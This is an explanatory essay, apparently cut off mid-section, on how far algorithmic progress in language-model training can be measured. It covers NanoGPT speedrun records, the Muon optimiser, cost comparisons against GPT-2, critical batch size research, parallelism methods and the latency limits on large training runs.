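The speedrun has recorded far larger gains. Keller Jordan started it in 2024 from Karpathy's 45-minute program. Entrants train a language model on FineWeb text until its validation loss reaches 3.28, using one machine with eight H100s. The rules of November 2024 allowed at most 124 million active parameters per token and forbade changes to the data other than the batch size, but permitted anything else.

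METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Wang (2026) reported a record of 77.34 seconds in June, down from 79.7 seconds, which brings the total speedup to 35-fold.

The NanoGPT speedrun record fell to about 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed there until July. It then dropped by 20% in three months, to 2 minutes and 20 seconds, although the plateau had made further gains look unlikely. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes this drop.

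Much of the early gain came from bringing an old design up to date. METR sorted the records by the origin of their main idea. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, techniques adapted from earlier work gave another factor of 3.0, and new inventions gave a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records relied on a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones. METR used its own judgement and help from a language model to sort the records, so the shares are rough. But a 31-fold speedup in under two years doesn't mean that the field's knowledge of training advanced by that much.

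The one early invention was Muon. An ordinary optimiser adjusts each parameter separately, whereas Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters as a unit. It takes a running average of recent gradients, which any matrix decomposition program can write as

G = U S Vᵀ,

where U and V describe directions and S says how strong the gradient is along each of them. Muon replaces G with approximately U Vᵀ, so that the update is about equally strong in every direction and a few dominant ones can't crowd out the rest. Computing the decomposition exactly would take too long. Muon therefore scales G down, calls the result X, and repeats the following step five times:

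X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ) X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)² X.

Muon's extra computation uses only matrix multiplications, which the chips do very quickly. According to the speedrun's notes, Muon needs about a third fewer samples and adds less than 2% to the running time. The first two records that used it cut the time from 31.4 to 22.3 minutes.

Muon might have needed just as few steps with the exact decomposition and still lost the race, because each step would have taken longer. The step-count track doesn't count the time per step. As Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) explains, all entrants use the same model and data, and may change only the optimiser, the starting values of the parameters, and settings such as the learning-rate schedule and weight decay. The entry that reaches the target loss in the fewest steps wins. If the batch size is also constant, fewer steps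 mean fewer samples processed, so this track measures sample efficiency. It can identify an optimiser that learns well but runs slowly, which somebody might later make faster. It can also favour an optimiser that nobody would use because each step takes too much computation.

The record in May 2026 was 2,930 steps, 2% below the best human entry of 2,990. AI agents found it in a search that used about 10,000 trial runs and 14,000 chip-hours, none of which counts towards the result. The main track doesn't count development either. METR (2026) estimates, very roughly, that each further 1% off the time costs $2,500 in human labour. At $3 per chip-hour, a 77-second run on eight chips costs about 52 cents, so a 1% improvement saves half a cent. Recovering the labour cost would take nearly 500,000 runs, so the work is worthwhile only if the ideas are useful elsewhere.

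### Less arithmetic or faster arithmetic

The speedrun's hardware never changes, so of the four factors, only less compute and better utilisation can explain its gains. Hans Gundlach tried to separate the two. He used language models to estimate the tokens and FLOP behind each record from its published logs, then compared these estimates with the recorded times. Nearly all of the fall in time matched a fall in compute. Everything else, including faster software and lower-precision arithmetic, contributed a speedup of only about 1.1 times.

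The contest's early notes support this. Karpathy's program took 19,560 steps to process 10 billion tokens, while the version that ran in 7.8 minutes took 3,242 steps to process 1.7 billion. The number of steps fell 6.0-fold and the time 5.8-fold, while the number of active parameters stayed at 124 million. Each step took about 0.14 seconds in both versions, so throughput (tokens processed per second) did not improve overall.

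Yet some of the records in between look like pure gains in throughput. Sharing Muon's extra arithmetic among the eight chips cut the time from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes, and a new version of PyTorch, the software library, cut it to 12.0. If those changes didn't affect the number of steps, they made each step 1.27 times as fast. Other changes must have slowed the steps by about as much. For example, untying the model's input and output tables can help it learn but leaves more parameters to update. Gundlach's 1.1 is therefore a net figure, so it doesn't show the engineering gains that offset the slowdown from better but slower methods.

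A contributor's rough estimates for 2025 support this. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes and the seconds each saved. The changes it classes as engineering saved 9 of the 28 seconds, about a third. The same problem arises in industry, where chips get faster and runs spread over more of them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that it takes a lot of work just to keep utilisation from falling. A company that succeeds will have the same utilisation as last year, so that figure won't show its engineers' work as progress.

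METR reports that Parker Whitfill, the critic of yearly estimates mentioned earlier, estimates a much larger speedup, 707-fold on fixed hardware since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019. According to METR, this includes throughput gains from 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention. His figure and Gundlach's 1.1 cover different periods, so they don't contradict each other. Gundlach's starts with Karpathy's 2024 program, which already had FlashAttention and other fast software. Dividing 707 by the speedrun's 31 leaves a factor of about 23 for the years before the contest.

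According to METR, the two agree that compute efficiency improved about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Over seven years, that compounds to 27- to 41-fold, so throughput would account for the remaining factor of 17 to 26 in Whitfill's total. Throughput would then have contributed a great deal to his total, though somewhat less than the saving in compute.

They do disagree about the years from 2019 to 2024. Gundlach estimates the throughput gain in that period from prices. Training the largest GPT-2 cost $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy repeated the training in 2024 for $672. Gundlach attributes a factor of 10 in this price drop to cheaper hardware and a factor of 3 to reduced compute, which leaves a factor of about 2.25 for better use of the chips. He warns that his inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

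One of them probably overstates the hardware's contribution. He takes the H100's peak rate as 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP per second, which applies only when half the values in a matrix are zero in a regular pattern. Ordinary training can't use this sparsity, and the usual peak is half as high. With the lower rate, hardware accounts for a factor of about 5 and better use of the chips for about 4.5.

Most of the remaining gap may come from how the two comparisons treat hardware. On a fixed modern chip, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic gives a large speedup, because an H100 has special circuits for 16-bit numbers. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on Google's TPUs, which already multiplied 16-bit numbers, so a comparison of what people paid in 2019 and 2024 doesn't include this gain. Whitfill's baseline is suited to measuring how badly old software would run today, while Gundlach's is closer to measuring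 how much better people have become at using the chips they have.

### What a falling price includes

Cost comparisons mix in even more. In January 2026 Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes, compared OpenAI's original training of the largest GPT-2 with a run of nanochat that scored slightly higher on CORE, a combination of 22 language tests. He calls the difference a 600-fold reduction in cost, or about 2.5-fold a year. The table breaks his figures down, using peak rates for 16-bit arithmetic of 0.42 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a TPU v3 device and 0.99 × 10¹⁵ for an H100. (Karpathy calls the TPU devices chips, but at that price and speed each is a board of four.)

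| | GPT-2, 2019 | nanochat, January 2026 | Old / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 32 TPU v3 devices | 8 H100s | |
| Elapsed time | 168 hours | 3.04 hours | 55 |
| Combined peak rate (FLOP per second) | 13.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7.9 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 |
| Most FLOP the hardware could have done | 8.1 × 10²¹ | 8.7 × 10¹⁹ | 94 |
| Price per device-hour | $8 | about $3 | 2.7 |
| Cost | about $43,000 | about $73 | 590 |

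The 2026 machine had a lower total speed than OpenAI's but finished 55 times sooner, so faster and more numerous chips can't explain the fall in time. Less compute and better utilisation together cut the cost by a factor of 94. The rest of the fall in cost came from cheaper hardware, since a dollar bought 6.3 times as much peak arithmetic as in 2019. Together, these changes cut the cost by a factor of about 590 (94 × 6.3).

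Dividing the factor of 94 between compute and utilisation takes some guesswork, because OpenAI didn't publish how many FLOP GPT-2's training took. The nanochat run performed 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, half of what its chips could have done in that time. If GPT-2 trained on 100 billion tokens in total, as Karpathy has claimed, the rule of thumb gives 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Nanochat would then have used 21 times less compute and achieved 4.5 times the utilisation. If GPT-2 processed twice as many tokens, the factors would be 42 and 2.2.

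Even the 21-fold saving isn't all due to better algorithms, because Nanochat had cleaner text and a better balance between model size and training tokens. The 2.5-fold annual rate also includes several years of falling hardware prices, so it overstates algorithmic progress. However, $73 is the relevant figure for somebody who just wants a model as good as GPT-2.

### How speed records mislead

Runs of the same program with different random seeds end with slightly different losses, so luck can affect any contest with a threshold. If a program's loss averages 3.281 with a standard deviation of 0.001, about one run in six will reach 3.28, and someone who tries ten seeds has an 82% chance of at least one success. The speedrun's early rules only recommended aiming for 3.278 to leave a margin. The current rules require enough repeated runs to show statistically that the average meets the target,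 and Prime Intellect describes a similar check on the step-count track. MLPerf also requires repeated runs, and it discards the fastest and slowest before averaging.

Reported training times can leave out setup. Timing in the speedrun starts only after the software has compiled the training program into instructions for the chips, which can take several minutes the first time. MLPerf also excludes some preparation, up to a limit. This is reasonable for runs that last weeks, because compilation is a negligible part of them. But a researcher who tests a new idea every few minutes also has to wait for the compiler, and will hardly notice if the timed part falls from 80 to 77 seconds.

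As runs get shorter, minor overheads also take up a larger share of the measured time. Loading data in the background saved about 1.5 seconds in 2025, which would have been 0.06% of the original 45 minutes but is 2% of a 77-second run. Reducing the number of certain adjustable values in the model from 64 to 56 saved another 1.5 seconds, apparently because of how eight chips divide them up and read them from memory. That change saves time on this machine but is not evidence of better learning.

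Weak baselines cause larger errors, especially in papers that introduce a new optimiser. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimisers after carefully tuning each one. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimisers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe could make a small model train up to twice as fast. A paper that used the untuned recipe as its baseline could therefore have claimed a twofold speedup for an optimiser that was no better than tuned AdamW. Giving every optimiser the same settings doesn't solve the problem, because settings that suit one may be poor for another. Comparing losses partway through training can also mislead, because the optimisers' ranking can change once the learning rate comes down.

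The speedrun gives some protection against badly tuned baselines, because every entry has to beat a record that many people have already tried to improve. The total speedup of 31-fold doesn't have this protection, because it is measured from the 2024 program, and one of the first changes to that program was to tune its learning rate.

A speedup on a small model may also not carry over to a large one. Wen and colleagues found that the fastest optimisers, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters, which is close to Muon's speedup in the speedrun. At 1.2 billion parameters, they were only 1.1 times as fast. If the advantage keeps shrinking, Muon would save little time in the largest runs, but four model sizes are too few to tell whether it will.

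Some evidence suggests that other gains persist in larger models. In October 2024 Jordan scaled the speedrun's program up to 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's program. The cost fell 2.5-fold, while the speedup on the small model at the time was about 3.5-fold. These figures use different targets, so they don't show exactly how much of the gain was lost, but most of it seems to have remained when the model was twelve times larger. METR also notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large Chinese models, adopted Muon. The developers had strong reasons to check that Muon worked at their scale, though their choice doesn't show how much time it saved.

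## Parallelisability, or how far more chips shorten training

The speedrun always uses eight chips, so its records don't show how much sooner a run would finish on eighty. The most common way to use more chips is data parallelism, in which each chip computes the gradient for its own share of the batch and the chips then average their results into one update. With more chips, a step can process a larger batch in about the same time. How much sooner training finishes depends on how much the larger batch reduces the number of steps.

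### Why a larger batch saves steps

The ideal gradient would be the average over all the text the model might process. A batch gives only an estimate of it, because each sample produces a slightly different gradient. Averaging cancels part of this noise and, as in an opinion poll, four times as many samples halve the typical error. While the batch is small, the update is mostly noise, and doubling the batch makes each step almost twice as useful. Once the batch is so large that its average nearly equals the ideal gradient, doubling it uses twice the compute for almost the same update.

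McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put this into mathematical form. If an optimiser step moves the parameters by ε times the estimated gradient, the loss falls on average by about

ε|G|² − ½ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ) / B),

where B is the batch size, G is the ideal gradient, H is the curvature of the loss (how the gradient changes as the parameters move) and Σ is the variation between the gradients of single samples. The first term is the gain from moving downhill, and the second is the cost of overshooting. Noise adds tr(HΣ) / B to that cost, where tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so noise costs less in a larger batch. With the best choice of ε,

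fall in loss per step = (fall with the ideal gradient) / (1 + B_noise / B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG).

B_noise is the gradient noise scale. A batch of this size reduces the loss by half as much as the ideal gradient would. A batch a tenth as large gives one eleventh of the ideal reduction, and a batch ten times as large gives ten elevenths.

The trade-off between steps and samples follows if the noise scale stays constant during the run. Let Smin be the number of steps that training would take with the ideal gradient. The actual number of steps is then

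S = Smin × (1 + B_noise / B),

and the number of samples processed is

E = B × S = Smin × B_noise + Smin × B.

As the batch shrinks, E approaches its minimum, Emin = Smin × B_noise. Dividing S by Smin and E by Emin, subtracting 1 from each and multiplying the results gives

(S / Smin − 1) × (E / Emin − 1) = 1.

The critical batch size is Emin / Smin. At that size, both brackets equal 1, so the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of samples. In theory, the critical batch size equals the noise scale. The noise scale changes as the model improves, so predicting the critical batch size requires averaging the noise scale over the run.

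### A worked example

Suppose a model needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 billion tokens to reach a target loss. Its critical batch size is 10 billion / 10,000, or 1 million tokens. The table assumes that the number of chips grows with the batch, so that every step takes the same time.

| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed | Chips | Speed relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
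| 0.25 million | 50,000 | 12.5 billion | 8 | 1 |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion | 32 | 2.5 |
| 4 million | 12,500 | 50 billion | 128 | 4 |
| 16 million | 10,625 | 170 billion | 512 | 4.7 |

Going from 8 chips to 32 makes the run 2.5 times as fast and uses 60% more compute. Going from 128 to 512 makes it only 18% faster and uses 3.4 times as much compute. The run takes at least 10,000 steps no matter how many chips the developer uses.

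The same equation can be written as E = Emin + B × Smin, so two finished runs with different batch sizes are enough to calculate the critical batch size. In the round-number example at the start, the small model processed 20 billion tokens with a batch of 1 million and 24 billion with a batch of 2 million. Increasing the batch by 1 million tokens added 4 billion tokens to the total, so Smin is 4,000 steps, Emin is 16 billion tokens and the critical batch size, Emin / Smin, is 4 million tokens. Both batches were below that size, which is why doubling the batch cut the number of steps by 40% while using only 20% more tokens.

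Using the noise scale to choose a batch size takes less computation than doing two full training runs, because it can be estimated during a single run. McCandlish and colleagues mostly use a simplified version, tr(Σ) / |G|², which ignores curvature. A program can estimate it by comparing the lengths of the gradients from a small batch and a large one, since noise makes the small-batch gradient longer.

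### The first experiments

Around 2018, researchers disagreed about whether large batches helped or harmed training. In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained 168,160 models on 35 combinations of network, optimiser and data set, and counted the steps each combination needed to reach a chosen error on held-out data. They tuned the learning rate and related settings again for every batch size, because settings that suit small batches can make large ones look worse than they are.

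In every case, doubling a small batch halved the number of steps, then the savings shrank, and finally a larger batch saved nothing. Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that large batches necessarily made the models worse, and they traced much of the earlier disagreement to differences in tuning and compute budgets. Lee and Jaggi (2020), in *Understanding the Effects of Data Parallelism and Sparsity on Neural Network Training*, found the same general trend, including in networks with some parameters removed.

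The batch size beyond which larger batches stopped shortening training varied widely. On the same photographs, the network ResNet-50 benefited from much larger batches than VGG-11 did. Making a transformer narrower let it benefit from larger batches, but changing the width of a simple image network made no difference. The choice of data set mattered less than the choice of network or optimiser.

McCandlish and colleagues tested their equation on eight tasks and found that it usually fitted well. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images, for a small network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million observations for the five-a-side version of the video game Dota 2. The noise scale predicted these sizes to within about a factor of ten. The Dota figure is the least reliable, because the researchers didn't have the resources to train that system at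 a range of batch sizes. Their lower bound is the batch size that OpenAI's Dota team was already using.

The critical batch size also rose tenfold or more during a typical run. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) explains this with the example of an image classifier, which first learns to detect edges and textures. These appear in nearly every picture, so a few pictures contain most of what it can use. Later it learns to tell cats from dogs, and it can learn something new from each of many more pictures. OpenAI predicted that larger batches would work for harder tasks and better models, which would let developers keep adding chips.

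### Larger models or more data

Developers usually enlarge a model and its training text together, so either could cause a rise in the critical batch size. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) separated the two effects using language models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Researchers normally have to fix the length of a run in advance so that the learning rate can fall on schedule. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the model's parameters, so they could stop each run as soon as the model reached its target loss.

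They define the critical batch size more strictly than McCandlish and colleagues do, as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more samples than an efficient small batch. In the worked example, a run with a batch of 0.25 million tokens processes 12.5 billion tokens. Adding 20% gives 15 billion tokens, which corresponds to a batch of 0.5 million tokens, half the critical batch size under McCandlish and colleagues' definition. Published critical batch sizes for the same training run can therefore differ by a factor of two or more because of the definition alone.

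When model size and data grew together, the critical batch size rose from about 0.5 million tokens at 151 million parameters to about 1.3 million at 1.2 billion. When Zhang and colleagues trained every model on 3.07 billion tokens, their fitted curve rose by only about 20% over the same range of sizes. When they trained a 302-million-parameter model on different amounts of text, the critical batch size rose about as much as it had when both grew. The extra data therefore accounted for nearly all of the increase. One theoretical reason model size had so little effect is that sufficiently wide networks train in almost the same way whatever their exact width, so they should also respond to batch size in the same way.

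Their results imply that the critical batch size grows roughly as D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. Training on a hundred times more tokens would allow a batch about 9 times as large, but would also take about 11 times as many steps. More data therefore makes training more parallelisable, because more chips can work on each step, but the run still takes longer.

Extrapolating the curve to today's largest runs is risky, because the largest experiments behind it used about 24 billion tokens. The DeepSeek model mentioned at the start was trained on about 14 trillion, nearly 600 times as many. For that much text, Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the curve, 17.75 × D^0.47, at about 27 million tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a coefficient of 22.91, which gives 35 million. DeepSeek used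 batches of about 60 million tokens, which doesn't contradict the curve, since a developer in a hurry might accept more than a 20% overhead.

### Measuring the critical batch size directly

The noise scale rests on assumptions that don't hold for language models. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. The simplified formula also assumes that the loss has the same curvature in every direction. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the critical batch size without using the noise scale, on the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data are public.

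They took copies of a model saved at various points in its training and continued each copy with several different batch sizes. When they multiplied the batch size by k, they multiplied the learning rate by √k. After another 2 billion tokens, they looked for the largest batch whose loss was no more than 0.01 worse than with smaller batches. This takes much less compute than a full run for every batch size, but it assumes that a large batch that has kept up for 2 billion tokens will continue to do so. The tolerance also matters, because on Kaplan and colleagues' curve, a difference of 0.01 at a loss of about 2.55 corresponds to roughly 8% of training compute.

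For both the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it didn't follow the same pattern over time. The noise scale explains well why returns diminish, but this result is a reason not to rely on it to set the batch size for a language model.

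A batch size that is right late in training is too large at the beginning. Merrill and colleagues therefore began training OLMo 1B with batches of 1,024 documents, then doubled the batch size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. They compared this run with runs at two constant batch sizes. All three processed 608 billion tokens in pretraining and another 50 billion in a final stage in which the learning rate fell to zero. The last column gives the error on correct answers to question-answering tests.

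| Batch size (documents) | Steps saved | Final training loss | Error on test answers (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |

Raising the batch size during training cut the number of steps from about 157,000 to 89,000 and gave a slightly lower loss. Training would have taken 43% less time on chips that could process the larger batches without slowing down. The small batch still did best on the test answers, so raising the batch size may have slightly hurt test performance. With one run of each kind, differences this small could also be due to chance. The constant large batch saved far more steps and ended with a loss only 0.007 higher, which many developers would consider a good trade-off.

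### When the equation fails

A larger batch doesn't always need more samples. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a schedule that many developers now use, in which the learning rate stays constant for most of the run and falls at the end. During the constant phase, small batches needed fewer tokens to reach high losses, as the equation predicts, but large batches needed fewer tokens to reach lower losses. Zhou and colleagues conclude that each target loss has a minimum batch size, below which the model can't reach that loss, and an optimal batch size, which uses the fewest tokens. Both sizes rise as the target loss falls.

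Part of this may come from the learning rate. Zhou and colleagues used the same rate, 0.0006, throughout these runs, whereas McCandlish and colleagues chose the best rate for each batch size. At a fixed rate, the noise in small batches keeps disturbing the parameters and prevents further progress. A lower rate would reduce that noise, so the minimum batch size may apply only at that learning rate. The result still matters to developers who follow this schedule, since they can't assume that the smallest batch is the most sample-efficient.

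Zhou and colleagues also raised the batch size during training, from 2 million tokens to 4, 5 and then 6 million, with an increase every 125 billion tokens. The training loss stayed below that of a run with a constant batch of 4 million, but their schedule takes about 12% more steps over the first 500 billion tokens. Their schedule improves sample efficiency, whereas that of Merrill and colleagues mainly saves steps.

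### Optimisers that make better use of large batches

The main obstacle to progress is noise when batches are small and the shape of the loss when they are large. If the loss curves steeply in one direction and gently in another, steps must be short to avoid overshooting in the steep direction, which makes progress slow in the gentle one. A better optimiser can compensate for this difference in curvature, so it should lower Smin more than Emin and raise the critical batch size.

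Shallue and colleagues observed this with momentum, which adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each update. Momentum needed as many steps as plain gradient descent at small batch sizes but far fewer at large ones, and doubling the batch kept halving the steps up to larger batch sizes. Preconditioning rescales the update to allow for differences between directions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, found much larger critical batch sizes with two preconditioned optimisers, Adam and K-FAC, than with momentum alone.

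Muon, the optimiser from the speedrun, also evens out its update across directions, which is a reason to expect it to tolerate large batches well. But AdamW, a version of Adam, already rescales each parameter's update. Muon's lead in the speedrun doesn't show whether it tolerates larger batches than AdamW, because a saving in steps at one batch size has several possible explanations. In the worked example, a run with a batch of 1 million tokens takes 20,000 steps. The table shows three ways a new optimiser could cut that by a third, to 13,333.

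| What the optimiser improves | Smin | Emin (tokens) | Critical batch size (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 10,000 | 10 billion | 1 million |
| Both minimums equally | 6,667 | 6.7 billion | 1 million |
| Only the minimum number of steps | 3,333 | 10 billion | 3 million |
| Only the minimum number of samples | 10,000 | 3.3 billion | 0.33 million |

All three improved optimisers would set the same record at that batch size, but with a batch of 4 million tokens they would take 8,333, 5,833 and 10,833 steps respectively. A fair test of Muon therefore has to tune both Muon and the optimiser it is compared with at several batch sizes, and compare how soon larger batches stop reducing the number of steps each one needs.

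### The work inside a step

Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but each step has a minimum duration. Serial time is the part of training time that no number of extra chips can remove. Some of it comes from having to compute a network's layers in order, since the second layer needs the output of the first, and the backward pass must then go through the layers in reverse.

Chips can share the work within these constraints in four main ways. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, relate each to a dimension of the problem:

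| Method | What the chips divide | Why they have to communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch | To average gradients before each update |
| Tensor parallelism | The matrices within a layer | To combine partial results after every one or two multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | The sequence of layers | To pass results from one group of layers to the next |
| Expert parallelism | The component networks of a mixture-of-experts model | To send each token to its experts and collect the results |

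Large training runs combine several kinds of parallelism. According to Epoch AI, Falcon-180B trained on 4,096 chips with 64-way data parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 8-way tensor parallelism (64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096).

A larger batch can also help within a step, by keeping the chips in a pipeline busy. Suppose eight groups of chips hold successive layers. If the whole batch passes through as one piece, seven groups are idle at any moment. Splitting the batch into 56 pieces lets the groups work on different pieces at once. The last piece leaves the pipeline after 63 turns, and each group works for 56 of them, or 89% of the time. A small batch can't be split into enough pieces to keep a long pipeline busy.

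In data parallelism, adding chips reduces the arithmetic each chip does per step but hardly changes how much data it must receive. To average their gradients, the chips add them up and then distribute the totals, so each chip receives nearly two numbers per parameter. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 2 bytes per number, that is about 4 gigabytes per step, whether there are a hundred chips or a thousand. With batches of 1 million tokens, the arithmetic for a step takes 1.5 seconds on eight chips from the opening example and 12 milliseconds on a thousand. If each chip can receive 400 gigabytes a second, the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, almost as long as the arithmetic on a thousand chips. Software can save some of this time by sending the first gradients while the chips compute the rest.

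The network's layout may also prevent chips from reaching their full communication speed when many exchange data at once. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a system for modelling machine-learning hardware, treats this limit separately from the amount of data a method has to exchange. A better way of averaging gradients helps only with the amount of data. Reading training data from storage rarely slows training on text, which needs less than a megabyte a second, but it can slow training on images, sound or video.

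### Why transformers replaced recurrent networks

In a recurrent network such as the LSTM, the state after each token depends on the state after the previous one. Even a single layer needs 4,096 operations in sequence to process a text of 4,096 tokens. Extra chips can work on other texts, but they can't start in the middle of this one.

During training, a transformer can process all 4,096 positions at once, because the text already exists and the model doesn't have to predict one token before predicting the next. Attention covers all the positions together in large matrix multiplications. The longest chain of dependent operations therefore grows with the number of layers, perhaps a few dozen, rather than with the length of the text. This advantage is separate from the transformer needing less training compute than an LSTM. A method could need the same amount of arithmetic as an LSTM and still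 finish much sooner if more of it could run in parallel.

Shallue and colleagues found that the transformer also benefits from processing more texts in parallel than the LSTM does. When both were trained on the same collection of sentences, larger batches continued to reduce the number of training steps for the transformer at sizes where they no longer did so for the LSTM. A developer with many chips could therefore split both the individual texts and the batch across more of them when training a transformer.

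A transformer can process the tokens of an existing text in parallel, but it has to generate new tokens in order, as an LSTM does, because each one depends on those before it. This affects training whenever the model learns from its own output.

### Long attempts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model has to finish an attempt before training can use it. If an attempt is 100,000 tokens long and the model produces 50 tokens a second, the attempt takes about 33 minutes. If every update waits for fresh attempts, 1,000 updates take at least 23 days. Running thousands of attempts in parallel gives a better estimate of the gradient but doesn't shorten this time. Training takes even longer if the task includes running a slow program or waiting for a person to reply.

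McCandlish and colleagues expected tasks with rare rewards or long time horizons to have noisier gradients and hence larger critical batch sizes. Dota fits this, with tens of thousands of games running in parallel and batches of over a million moments of play. Long tasks can use many chips at once and still take a long time to learn, because running more attempts in parallel doesn't shorten each attempt.

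Developers can shorten the wait by updating the model before the slowest attempts have finished, or by training it on attempts from a slightly older version. The chips then spend less time idle, but the attempts no longer show exactly how the current model behaves. If that makes each update less useful, the run needs more updates and loses some of the time saved.

### How large a training run could become

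Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how much compute a training run could use if it had to finish in three months. They simulated a simplified network and searched for the best way to divide the work among chips. They found that, with 2024 technology, utilisation would start to fall at about 10²⁸ FLOP and no number of chips could complete a run above about 10³¹ FLOP in time. In Epoch AI's account of the work, both limits are twice as high.

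The lower limit arises because using more chips leaves each one with a smaller piece of each matrix. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ FLOP but only about 3d² memory reads and writes. If d halves, the arithmetic falls eightfold but the memory traffic falls only fourfold. Once the pieces are small enough, the chips spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

The upper limit comes from latency, the minimum delay before a message arrives, however short the message is. Epoch AI works through a case with 120 layers, two matrix multiplications per layer, one forward and one backward pass, and a delay of 9 microseconds after each multiplication:

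shortest possible step = 2 × 2 × 120 × 9 microseconds = 4.3 milliseconds.

About 1.8 billion such steps fit into three months. With batches of 4 million tokens, the model can process about 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough to train a model with about 360 trillion parameters at the Chinchilla study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The rule of thumb then gives about 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds up to 2 × 10³¹. More chips can't raise this limit, because waiting for messages takes up the whole three months.

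The batch size has a large effect on these limits, since larger batches need fewer steps for the same text. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it could grow with the cube root of the number of parameters. Zhang and colleagues had published their faster growth rate only days earlier, and using it in the simulation raises the point at which utilisation starts to fall from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Because this more than hundredfold change comes from one measurement on models with at most 1.2 billion parameters, the estimate is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for forecasting.

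A shallower network would also shorten each step, but there is little research on how much performance it would lose. Better hardware looks less promising, because latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant property of chips since 2017. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* lists this "latency wall" as one of four possible constraints, along with power, chip manufacturing and data. It concludes that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Such a run would be ten times the size at which utilisation would start to fall under the original assumptions, but a hundredth of the absolute limit.

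Data may run short first. A dense model trained with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would need about 260 trillion tokens, more than the 240 trillion in DCLM's raw pool. Repeating text wouldn't fully solve the problem, partly because runs on repeated data tend to do best with smaller batches, which need more steps.

### What a measurement of parallelisability has to include

The task, the algorithm, the hardware and the target loss all affect how far extra chips shorten a training run. This complicates the suggestion in OpenAI's 2020 post that training speed could measure how parallelisable the learning of a capability is. Learning to play Dota can make use of far larger batches than learning to reconstruct small pictures. On a single task, momentum or a different network can raise the useful batch size. The critical batch size also rises as the loss falls, so a lower target loss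 allows larger batches. A faster chip can lower the scale up to which training is efficient, even with the same task and algorithm. Epoch AI finds that this limit is lower for the H100 than for the older A100, because the chip's arithmetic improved more than its memory and network did.

A useful measurement holds all of these fixed and varies only the number of chips. Nvidia's MLPerf times for DeepSeek-V3 come close to this. Increasing the number of GB300 chips fourfold, from 256 to 1,024, made the run 3.98 times as fast, which is nearly perfect scaling. A further tenfold increase, to 10,240, made it only 5.8 times as fast. These times don't show how much of the loss came from communication and how much from larger batches that needed more samples. Separating the two requires the number of steps, the number of samples and the time per step.

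A faster method can be less parallelisable. If a new method halves Emin in the worked example to 5 billion tokens and leaves Smin at 10,000 steps, a run with a batch of 1 million tokens takes 15,000 steps instead of 20,000, which would be a new speed record. But with four times as many chips and a batch of 4 million tokens, the old method becomes 1.6 times as fast and the new one only 1.33 times, because the new method's critical batch size is half as large.

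## Which measure fits which constraint

Developers with different numbers of chips, or different amounts of text, money or time, can therefore have good reason to choose different methods.

### Three recipes for the same loss

Suppose three recipes train a language model to the same validation loss on the same type of chip. Recipe P makes many passes over a small collection of text. Q makes one pass over a larger collection, and R makes one pass over an even larger one, in batches four times the size of Q's. The last column assumes $3 per chip-hour.

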